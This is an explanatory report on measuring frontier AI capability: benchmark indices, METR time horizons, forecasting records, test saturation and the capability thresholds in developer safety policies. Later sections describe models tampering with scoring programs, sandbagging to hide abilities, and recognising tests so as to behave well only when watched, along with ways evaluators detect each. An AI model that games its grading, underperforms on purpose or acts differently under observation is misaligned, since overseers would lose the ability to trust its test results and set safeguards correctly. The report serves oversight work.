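A benchmark's slope determines how wide a range of capability it can measure. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, about 145, but slopes of 0.21 and 0.08. A model needs about 13 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models of similar ability well, but only over a narrow range. Models above that range all score near 100%, and those below it score near zero. Because such extreme scores do little to distinguish models, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its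 scores are between 10% and 90%.

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A two-point lead is small, raising an expected score from 50% to 55% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.1. An overall lead can also hide differences between subjects. In software engineering alone, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 and GPT-6 Astra 164, so a company choosing a model to write code should prefer Claude Fable 5.1.

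The index is well suited to long-term monitoring because Epoch AI can add a new benchmark as soon as a few models have been tested on it, and can drop an old one and still compare new models with earlier ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, describes how to use it to detect a sudden acceleration in capability growth, such as one caused by AI automating AI research.

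The disadvantage is that a point on the index has no meaning outside it. The essay *General capability* compares the index with IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. The statistical model determines the size of the steps, so a straight line on the index doesn't prove that capability is growing steadily. High scores don't guarantee useful work either. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

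Researchers are trying to combine the strengths of the two scales. *BRIDGE* (2026) uses AI models' results to predict how long a task would take a person, so that researchers can express the difficulty of a benchmark's tasks in hours without a new human study. The predictions still require human completion times for some of the tasks.

### The UK AI Security Institute's trends report

Unlike Epoch AI, government testers need to know about particular dangers, such as hacking and biological weapons. A general index could rise while a model's hacking ability stayed the same, so the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks each area separately. It draws on the institute's tests of more than 30 systems, normally with ten runs of each task per model.

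The institute sorted hacking tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. On average, models completed apprentice-level tasks, which need less than a year of experience, just over 10% of the time in early 2024 and 50% in late 2025. In 2025 the institute also tested the first model that could complete any expert-level tasks, which typically need more than ten years of experience.

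The institute also applied METR's method to its hacking tasks. The length of tasks that models could complete with a 50% success rate rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. The institute describes eight months as an upper bound, so the true doubling time could be shorter. Its task lengths are less certain than METR's because experts estimated them rather than timing people doing the tasks.

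In chemistry and biology, the institute compares models with people with doctorates or equivalent experience. These experts scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions and 48% on chemistry. Models scored 40% below the biology experts in 2022, first beat them in 2024 and exceeded their score by about 60% in 2025, which would be a score of about 61%.

An expert baseline makes a score much easier to interpret, since a reader who didn't know that experts score 38% might think 61% was a poor result. But the baseline is less useful for tracking growth once models have passed it. Scores on questions also don't measure how much a model helps someone in a laboratory, so the institute ran a separate study of people without a scientific background. Participants who used AI had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a workable plan for recovering a virus than those who had only the internet.

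The institute also found that results depend on the software around the model, which gives it tools and breaks its work into steps. In late 2024, the best such software raised success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40% over a basic setup. An evaluator who upgrades this software between generations will credit the new model with some gains that came from the software. But evaluators may underestimate what users can do with the model if they never upgrade it. Running the old model again with the new software would show how much of the gain came from the model and how much from the software.

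The report covers models released up to October 2025, so the capability levels it gives are out of date. A one-hour horizon in mid-2025 would have grown to nearly five hours by December 2026 if it doubled every eight months, or to about 23 hours if it doubled every four. Any overseer working from a report this old has to extrapolate, and the result depends more on the trend they choose than on the starting point.

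### Extrapolation and its record

Extrapolating an exponential trend takes one line of arithmetic: multiply the current horizon by 2 raised to the number of doubling times that will pass. The three trends in METR's January 2026 suite give very different predictions. Starting from o3's 121 minutes in April 2025, the horizon in late November 2026 would be:

- about 16 hours on the trend since 2019
- about 44 hours on the trend since 2023
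- about 193 hours on the trend since 2024.

GPT-6 Astra's figure of about a working week is closest to the middle prediction. The match is rough, because METR changed its tasks in the meantime, but the long-run trend was clearly too slow.

Kwa and colleagues had faced the same choice in 2025, when they estimated how soon AI would complete software tasks that take a person a month, or 167 working hours. The trend since 2019 gave a central estimate of mid-2029. The trend of 2024 and 2025 gave a 50% chance that this would happen by the end of 2027, but it was based on only seven models. They warned that most of their uncertainty came from factors the calculation left out, such as a change in the trend or a difference between the test tasks and real work.

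Forecasters who compromised between the two trends have mostly been too cautious. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. Less than two months later, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours because the suite had few tasks hard enough for the model. Even so, Cotra concluded in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast was much too conservative. By November the leading models' horizon was about a working week, or 40 hours, which was at the edge of her range.

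In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a wider set of forecasts from the previous 18 months. Superforecasters (professional-grade forecasters) and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

Todd included his own mistakes, such as underestimating progress on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. In August 2025 he predicted that the best score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Models had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026. He did better on METR's 80% horizon. He predicted six hours by the end of 2026, which seemed on track in October. Most forecasters expected three hours, which models reached in April.

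He gives two reasons for his errors. Epoch AI had found faster progress since 2024, but in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that steady progress produces uneven gains in a percentage score. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%.

Epoch AI's equation can be used to check how much of the FrontierMath surprise the second reason explains. It assumes that steady growth in capability produces steady growth in the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the score. The score rose from 24% after the announcement of o3 in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, an increase of 0.78 in log-odds. A forecaster who assumed the same pace would have predicted about 55% for September 2026, which is closer to the actual 94% than Todd's 32%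 but still far too low. Reaching 94% required an increase of 3.1 in log-odds, four times as much in nine months as in the whole of the previous year.

Forecasts over shorter periods have a better record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares predictions for 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, which was almost exactly right. Forecasts were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, and about 13 points too low on a test of simple computer tasks. Overseers should therefore rely more on one-year forecasts than on longer ones, but still expect some large misses, especially in hacking.

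Long-range forecasts of specific achievements have been the least accurate. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. He reports that AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027.

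These errors were all in the same direction, but they mostly concern benchmarks. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He used scores on Epoch AI's index to estimate METR horizons for recent models, then compared these estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

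Some of that gap may come from whose time the companies count. If they measure tasks by how long their own experienced staff would take, the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and its maintainers would explain much of it. The remaining factor of roughly two to eight could reflect messier tasks or errors in converting the index into hours. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted, which a constant difference in how people count hours can't explain. A company deciding how much work to give its agents should therefore measure growth on its own tasks, and use the public trends mainly as a warning of what the next models may be able to do.

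## Keeping measurements valid as models improve

A capability test stops being useful once the best models pass nearly everything in it, which researchers call saturation. Saturation is easy to see on an ordinary benchmark. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on subjects from genetics to law. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The gaps between leading models became small enough to be noise, and developers stopped reporting the scores.

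METR's time horizon has no maximum score, but it can still saturate. METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only by finding tasks that the model fails. When failures become rare, the estimate keeps rising but its uncertainty range gets much wider.

### How METR's suite saturated

One warning sign is an uncertainty range whose top is far above the estimate. On METR's January 2026 suite, the top of the range was about 2 times the estimate for the original GPT-4 and 2.3 times for Claude Opus 4.5. METR had just raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Without that change, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5 would have stayed at 4.4 times.

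The improvement lasted three weeks, until METR tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February and the ratio jumped to 5.5. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had pointed out in January that comparisons between models are slightly more precise than the individual estimates because models' results are correlated.

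Nguyen and Fithian note that Claude Mythos Preview was the last model METR added to the main public chart. The replacement suite, with much longer tasks, arrived on 20 November. If the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, it more than tripled during the six months when the chart had no new readings.

### Why the choice of method began to matter

In March 2026 METR described a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software included a regularisation term, a penalty used to avoid fitting noise, which in this case penalised steep curves. Correcting the mistake lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12. Estimates for earlier models changed less.

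The strongest models were the most affected because they fail few tasks. A weaker model succeeds on many short tasks and fails many long ones, which constrains the curve at both ends. Claude Opus 4.6 had few failures on long tasks, and the suite had no tasks above 30 hours. The 50% point therefore depended heavily on the slope, which METR had to estimate mostly from shorter tasks.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks and there is little evidence about longer ones. The time-horizon formula gives a 50% horizon of about 10 hours with a slope of 0.6 and about 21 hours with a slope of 0.41.

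A few mistakes on trivial tasks can make the fitted curve much flatter, so that it crosses 50% at a longer task length. The fitting software finds the curve that makes the observed results most probable, and the penalty for each result is the negative logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. A failure on a task with a predicted 50% chance of success adds a penalty of 0.69, while a failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance adds 6.9, ten times as much.

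METR demonstrated this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. Errors in the human times may also have inflated the figures for leading models. METR roughly estimated that correcting these errors would cut those figures by about 30%, but it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. People had completed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR used estimated human times for the rest.

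Corrections can also raise the horizons, and ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts does so by 28% to 47%. An overseer should therefore calculate the result with several reasonable methods. If the results differ by more than the gap between two models, the suite can no longer reliably measure that gap.

Using the same slope for every model would reduce the sensitivity without making predictions less accurate. METR found that a shared slope gave the best predictions of results left out of the fit, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy.

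### What longer tasks cost

The obvious remedy, adding longer tasks, would be expensive. Two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the human attempts in METR's 2025 study combined. METR pays at least $50 an hour, according to Lee, so wages alone would be at least $160,000. If half the attempts failed and METR needed two successes per task, the time would double to 6,400 hours. Paying specialist rates and designing the tasks could push the total cost past $1 million.

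Doubling the length of the tasks doubles the hours of human work, but keeps the suite useful for only one more doubling of the models' time horizon, which takes about 3.6 months at the recent pace. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because many would have to leave their jobs to take part.

Long tasks may be less valid tests as well as more expensive ones. A reply to the essay *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most work taking people more than 16 hours isn't fully self-contained. It concludes that maintaining the time horizon in its original form will at some point not be worth the effort. The reply suggests training AI judges to estimate how long tasks take, so that people would not need to attempt them.

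Another option is to choose long tasks that a computer can check easily. In April 2026 METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark in which AI agents rebuild existing programs. The agents completed tasks that would take people weeks, including rebuilding a 16,000-line program. Such tasks extend the range of measurement, but only for work with a clear right answer.

### Contaminated test data

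A test is contaminated if its tasks or solutions were in the model's training data. The model may then remember an answer instead of working it out. A model that does much better on public tasks than on similar private ones may have seen the public ones during training. The simplest check is to recalculate the result without the public tasks.

In METR's suite, 34 of the 228 tasks are public. Leaving them out changed most models' 50% time horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

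METR thinks the difference probably isn't due to contamination, although it looks that way. Anthropic said it had not trained on the tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Almost all of the difference came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems that mostly involve optimisation, and Claude Opus 4.6 is unusually good at that kind of work in general. To separate contamination from general skill properly, an evaluator would need to write new private tasks that closely resemble the public ones.

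A developer can also inflate a score without seeing the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours. METR had only 14 tasks in that range, and their topics were public. Training heavily on those topics, even by accident, could raise a model's horizon without much improvement elsewhere.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. If the software around the model breaks, or the model runs out of tokens before finishing a task, an evaluator may record a failure that has little to do with the model's ability. Evaluators can usually spot the problem in the transcripts, which may contain garbled commands or end exactly at the token limit.

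METR adjusts its software on a small set of development tasks, then runs the real test on different tasks, so that the adjustments don't simply fit the test. Afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens.

When METR moved to a new testing platform, it ran the same tasks on both the old one and the new one. GPT-4o's horizon fell 35%, from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 minutes, and the horizon for OpenAI's o3 fell 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose 34%, although the difference in its task scores was not statistically significant. An evaluator who wants to rule out a dangerous ability should therefore try several setups and use the best result.

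### Models that exploit the scoring

A model can also pass a task by finding the answer online or tampering with the program that marks it. Signs of this include edits to the marking files and success on long tasks after very little work. METR uses language models and keyword searches to pick out suspicious runs for its reviewers to check.

Correcting scores for cheating can change a time-horizon estimate more than any choice of curve. The two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, 11 and 270 hours, are 4.6 doublings apart, or about 17 months of progress at the recent pace. When the gap is this large, evaluators should publish both figures and the rule they used to decide what counts as cheating. They should also fix the tasks that made cheating easy, as METR did in January, though each fix makes new results slightly less comparable with old ones.

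### Deliberate underperformance

A model that hides its abilities during a test is said to be sandbagging. A developer might then release it with weak safeguards because the test seemed to show that it couldn't do anything harmful. Evaluators should be suspicious if a model does much worse on dangerous tasks than its results on similar harmless ones would predict.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute studied how well evaluators can detect models that underperform on purpose. One team prepared five models, some of which did this under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify them.

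Training was better at recovering the hidden ability. After training on a single correct demonstration of the task, the sandbagging models consistently showed their full performance. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that a model was sandbagging. But the higher score is a better estimate of what the model can do, which is usually what a safety decision depends on. Outside evaluators can use this check only if the developer lets them train the model.

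### Models that recognise a test

Models' ability to recognise tests is a particular problem for measurements of behaviour, because a model may follow the rules only when it detects signs of a test. Some models' written reasoning includes comments that a scenario looks artificial. But a model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so the absence of such comments is only weak evidence that the test went unrecognised.

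In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether models can tell evaluations from real use. They showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts of both kinds, drawn from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with a human baseline of 0.92. The score is the probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real example, so guessing would score 0.5. Models have improved considerably since then and are probably better at this now.

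The best check is to build tests from records of real use and compare how the model behaves in the tests and after release. If it cheats in 1% of tests but 5% of similar real tasks, the test result does not reliably predict how it will behave in use.

### Whether the tasks are realistic

A test can pass all of these checks and still measure the wrong thing. Lee argues that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to mark, while real work often involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is good. He expects this difference to matter more as tasks get longer. Naam, who found the large gap between extrapolated horizons and company data, also complains that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can score.

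METR agrees with much of the criticism. It says in its guidance that the tasks are much cleaner than most paid work, and that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it. METR has also found that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

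METR defends the horizon by saying that it describes one kind of work, and that METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. This is a good reason to use the chart to detect acceleration.

The judgement tasks in the November suite partly answer the critics. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but they rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing them, according to Newsroom America. A year earlier, models had been "clearly below the bar". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests but said much more work was needed. Ratings like these are more realistic than automatic scores but harder to turn into a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects this to remain difficult.

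### Alternatives to benchmarks

Overseers can also measure how AI affects real work. The four main methods differ a lot in cost and tend to produce different kinds of errors.

| Method | Cost | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity trial | High: months of paid work | Too low if people refuse to work without AI |
| Staff survey | Low: a few days | Often too high, because people misjudge their own speed |
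| Transcript analysis | Low per task, once the logs are available | Too high if AI leads people to do less valuable extra work |
| Field data | Low for the company, but outsiders need its cooperation | Either way, because the company and its staff choose the tasks |

A productivity trial randomly assigns tasks to be done with or without AI, so it gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect. In METR's first trial, published in 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They believed it had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust staff surveys. Anthropic still relied partly on a survey of its researchers in February 2026, when its tests had become too easy for the latest model.

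Trials have become harder to run since then. METR redesigned its second trial in February 2026 because wider use of AI had created selection effects. If the people who gain most from AI are also the least willing to work without it, they will avoid the trial or withhold the tasks where AI helps most, and the measured benefit will be too small.

In transcript analysis, a person or an AI system reads the logs of completed work and estimates how long it would have taken without AI. Suppose an engineer uses an agent to build a dashboard in one hour, and building it by hand would have taken 20. Transcript analysis would put the saving at 19 hours. But if she would never have built the dashboard by hand, and it is worth only two hours of her time, the real gain is one hour. METR's work on task substitution explains why estimates of AI's benefit can differ widely depending on whether researchers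 look at the old tasks, the new tasks or the value produced.

Field data come from a company's everyday work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress would probably not increase as much as these figures, because research has many other bottlenecks.

Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that, by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

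Agents' success rate in real use may stay flat even as they become much more capable, because staff give them harder work as they improve. A company can correct for this by giving every new model the same sample of old tasks.

Outsiders can't easily check any of these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential Anthropic information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but readers can't judge whether the redacted evidence supports them. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations.

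An overseer with a limited budget could start with transcript analysis and run a small trial once a year. If transcript analysis tends to overstate the benefit and the trial tends to understate it, the true benefit is probably between the two estimates.

### Replacing a test without breaking the series

When a new test replaces an old one, models of very different ability need to be run on both. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell, but those of the five 2025 models with results on both suites rose by an average of 23% (geometric mean). Multiplying every old result by the same number to convert it to the new suite would therefore have distorted the trend.

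An overseer replacing a test can avoid most of the trouble by following a few rules:

- **Start early.** If a new suite takes nine months to build and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the horizon will grow almost sixfold in the meantime. For a suite whose longest tasks take 30 hours, work on the replacement should start when the best model reaches about five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed that point in November 2025.
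- **Test weak and strong models on both suites.** Developers withdraw old models, so this can't wait. By January 2026, some of the models METR had tested earlier were no longer available.
- **Change one thing at a time.** METR changed its tasks and its testing platform together, but it also ran the old tasks on both platforms. This showed that the platform accounted for only a small part of the change in results.
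- **Keep some tasks unchanged.** METR carried over 102 tasks without revision. If a model's results on those stay the same but its horizon changes, the other tasks are responsible.
- **Convert the thresholds too.** If a company requires extra safeguards at four hours on the old suite, the equivalent on the new one is about 4.9 hours, based on the 23% difference for recent models. Leaving the threshold at four hours would tighten the rule without anyone having decided to do so.
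- **Publish both series during the overlap.** Each result should carry the version of the suite, the software and the scoring rules, so that someone can recalculate it if an error turns up later.

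## Setting thresholds, warnings and test intervals

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. A threshold set at a four-hour time horizon is simple to apply, because the rule and the test use the same unit. Most thresholds that AI developers publish are harder to apply. They describe something a model could do in the world, such as help a science graduate make a chemical weapon, and somebody has to judge which test results would show that a model can do it.

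A company can set a threshold score in advance, or it can weigh all the evidence when it has to decide. A score is harder to argue with, but it stops working when the test saturates. Weighing the evidence works better when tests change, but it leaves the company more room to reach the answer it wants.

Anthropic admits in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, that it can't yet specify which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It has chosen to weigh the evidence instead, and wants developers to make a strong argument that the risk is low.

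### What three developers promise

Anthropic's policy has thresholds for four abilities:

- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe
- standing in for the world's few leading specialists in developing new weapons of that kind
- sabotaging an organisation that relies heavily on AI, most likely an AI company
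- automating or dramatically speeding up research in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking and AI self-improvement, with two levels for each. A "High" model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" model opens up new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment.

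All three companies have a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which makes it a good one to compare.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | High: as useful as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months | AI use makes progress substantially faster than historical rates, or a model can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI |
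| What triggers a test | New models and periodic risk reports | New frontier models, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | Regular testing, with an alert level meant to give warning before the next test |
| Who decides | The company, which has a responsible scaling officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What follows | Security research, logging of all critical AI development, alignment assessments and an externally reviewed risk report | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt to development until the company has defined adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a written safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

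If AI doubled the speed of a company's progress, the company would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. Google DeepMind's threshold contains no number, so nobody could say for certain whether the company had reached it. OpenAI's Critical level has the most drastic consequence of the three, but a company would reach it last.

### How early a warning has to come

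A threshold does little good if a company discovers that its model has crossed it and then needs months to build the safeguards. The usual remedy is an early warning threshold, a lower level that models should cross first. How much lower it should be depends on how many months capability takes to double (D), how many months pass between tests (I), and how many months the company needs to respond (L).

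In the worst case, a model scores just below the warning level on the day of a test. The company does nothing for I months. The next test sets off the warning, and the response takes another L months. Over that whole time capability grows by a factor of:

growth = 2^((I + L) / D)

The warning level can therefore be no higher than the level of concern divided by this factor. With a doubling time of four months, a test every six months and a two-month response, the factor is 2^(8/4), or 4, so the warning level can be at most a quarter of the level of concern. The table applies the formula to a company that wants safeguards in place before its models reach a 40-hour time horizon.

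| Doubling time | Test interval | Response time | Growth factor | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | 2 months | 4.0 | 10 hours |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | 2.4 | 17 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 6 months | 8.0 | 5 hours |
| 7 months | 6 months | 2 months | 2.2 | 18 hours |
| 2 months | 6 months | 2 months | 16.0 | 2.5 hours |

The last row is the most worrying because halving the doubling time squares the growth factor over the same period. If a company set its warning at 10 hours when the doubling time was four months, and didn't notice that the doubling time had fallen to two months, its models could be at 160 hours by the time the safeguards were ready.

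The company can keep the same warning level if it tests more often. Rearranging the formula gives the longest safe interval, where M is the level of concern divided by the warning level:

I = D × log₂ M − L

With a margin of 4 and a two-month doubling time, the company would have to test every two months. If its response took four months, even continuous testing would leave no spare time, so the company would need to set a lower warning level or build safeguards in advance.

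The formula gives a minimum margin because it assumes the test is accurate. The upper end of the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the estimate. To allow for an error that large, the company in the first row would have to act at an estimate of about 4.3 hours instead of 10. For an index where progress is linear, the margin is subtracted from the threshold. At 29 points a year, the margin for eight months is about 19 points.

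Response time also tends to be longer than it looks, because it includes running the test, arguing about the result and getting a decision. Any outside review the company waits for adds to it. METR took more than seven weeks to review Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, receiving the supporting documents on 6 March and delivering the final versions on 27 April.

The date from which test intervals are counted matters just as much. A company that tests only before a public release may already have used the model internally for months, and the risk from automated research arises from internal use. An early version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024, avoided this by setting a goal of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and every three months of further training. Tests triggered by growth in effective compute automatically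 become more frequent when development speeds up.

### False alarms and missed crossings

A low warning level can lead an organisation to prepare safeguards too early. In the example with a factor of 4, the warning comes two to eight months before the level of concern, depending on when the tests fall, so the safeguards may be ready six months before anyone needs them. If progress slows, they may never be needed.

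Whether that is worth paying for depends on the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, F the cost of acting needlessly and M the cost of failing to act in time. Acting has an expected cost from false alarms of (1 − p) × F, and waiting has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is cheaper when:

p > F / (F + M)

If unnecessary safeguards cost $20 million and missing a threshold crossing would cost $1 billion, the company should act as soon as the probability of a crossing is above about 2%.

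This rule is hard to apply to catastrophic risks. If M is enormous, almost any probability justifies acting, so the alarm is always on and is no longer useful as a warning. A company can get around this by requiring stronger evidence for more costly actions. A 2% chance may be enough to order a second test and start work on security, while stopping a training run would need a much higher probability. Anthropic's policy leaves this approach open for automated research, acknowledging in a note beside the threshold that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds, with less demanding safeguards, may be sensible.

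### Anthropic's February report and the staff survey

Anthropic's use of its threshold for automated AI research is unusually well documented because METR reviewed two of the company's risk reports, the second as part of an eleven-week examination of Anthropic's data.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research and was not very close to doing so, and that the risk was therefore very low. The model had saturated most of the tests of its ability to work alone. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, which asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if staff made modest improvements to the software around it.

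METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious weaknesses in this evidence. The most reassuring answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who put the chance at 1% and those who put it at 49% would therefore have given the same answer, although those two estimates could lead to opposite decisions under the cost rule above.

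Five of the 16 had first chosen a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured anyone, but pointed out that following up only the worrying answers could bias the result. Employees could also see from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule a higher risk level in or out.

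METR also objected to the argument itself. AI could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research. Progress might then speed up dramatically even though no model had fully replaced the researchers.

In May 2026 METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim, although it agreed that the risk was very low. It based its agreement largely on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of credible reports that the model had automated any important field during months of public use. A company deciding whether to use a new model doesn't have months of public use to draw on. By the time METR finished, Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

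METR recommended a larger survey with neutral wording and an option for probabilities below 1%. It also asked for leading indicators, such as trends in algorithmic efficiency and research spending.

### A threshold based on the pace of progress

Anthropic's policy now has two ways of reaching the threshold for AI research. The first is that models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The second is that the rate of progress in overall AI capability doubles, compared with both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without that help over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and that continuing the trend would bring even greater acceleration.

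Doubling the rate means getting two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

This is far harder to achieve than doubling researchers' output. If computing power still grows only threefold, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much labour that would take. Algorithmic research needs both labour and computing power for experiments, and if the two matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Tripling that pace with a fixed supply of experimental computing power therefore takes about nine times as much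 effective labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but thinks the current figure may be nearer ten because the easiest discoveries are made first.

Staff productivity is therefore a poor measure of progress. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled researchers' effective output, if the new code was as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Even if he is right, doubling output would leave overall progress well short of the threshold.

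### The August report

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which covered models up to 15 July, was the first to use the revised threshold. The company said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was less confident than before that it had not met the threshold. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) adds that the company was keeping a more powerful model for internal use and was not slowing development broadly.

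The private version of the report expressed more doubt. Its central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic considered that estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two. METR calculated from the report's figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

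No available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was literally consistent with the estimate, but it suggested a gap that nobody could measure. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

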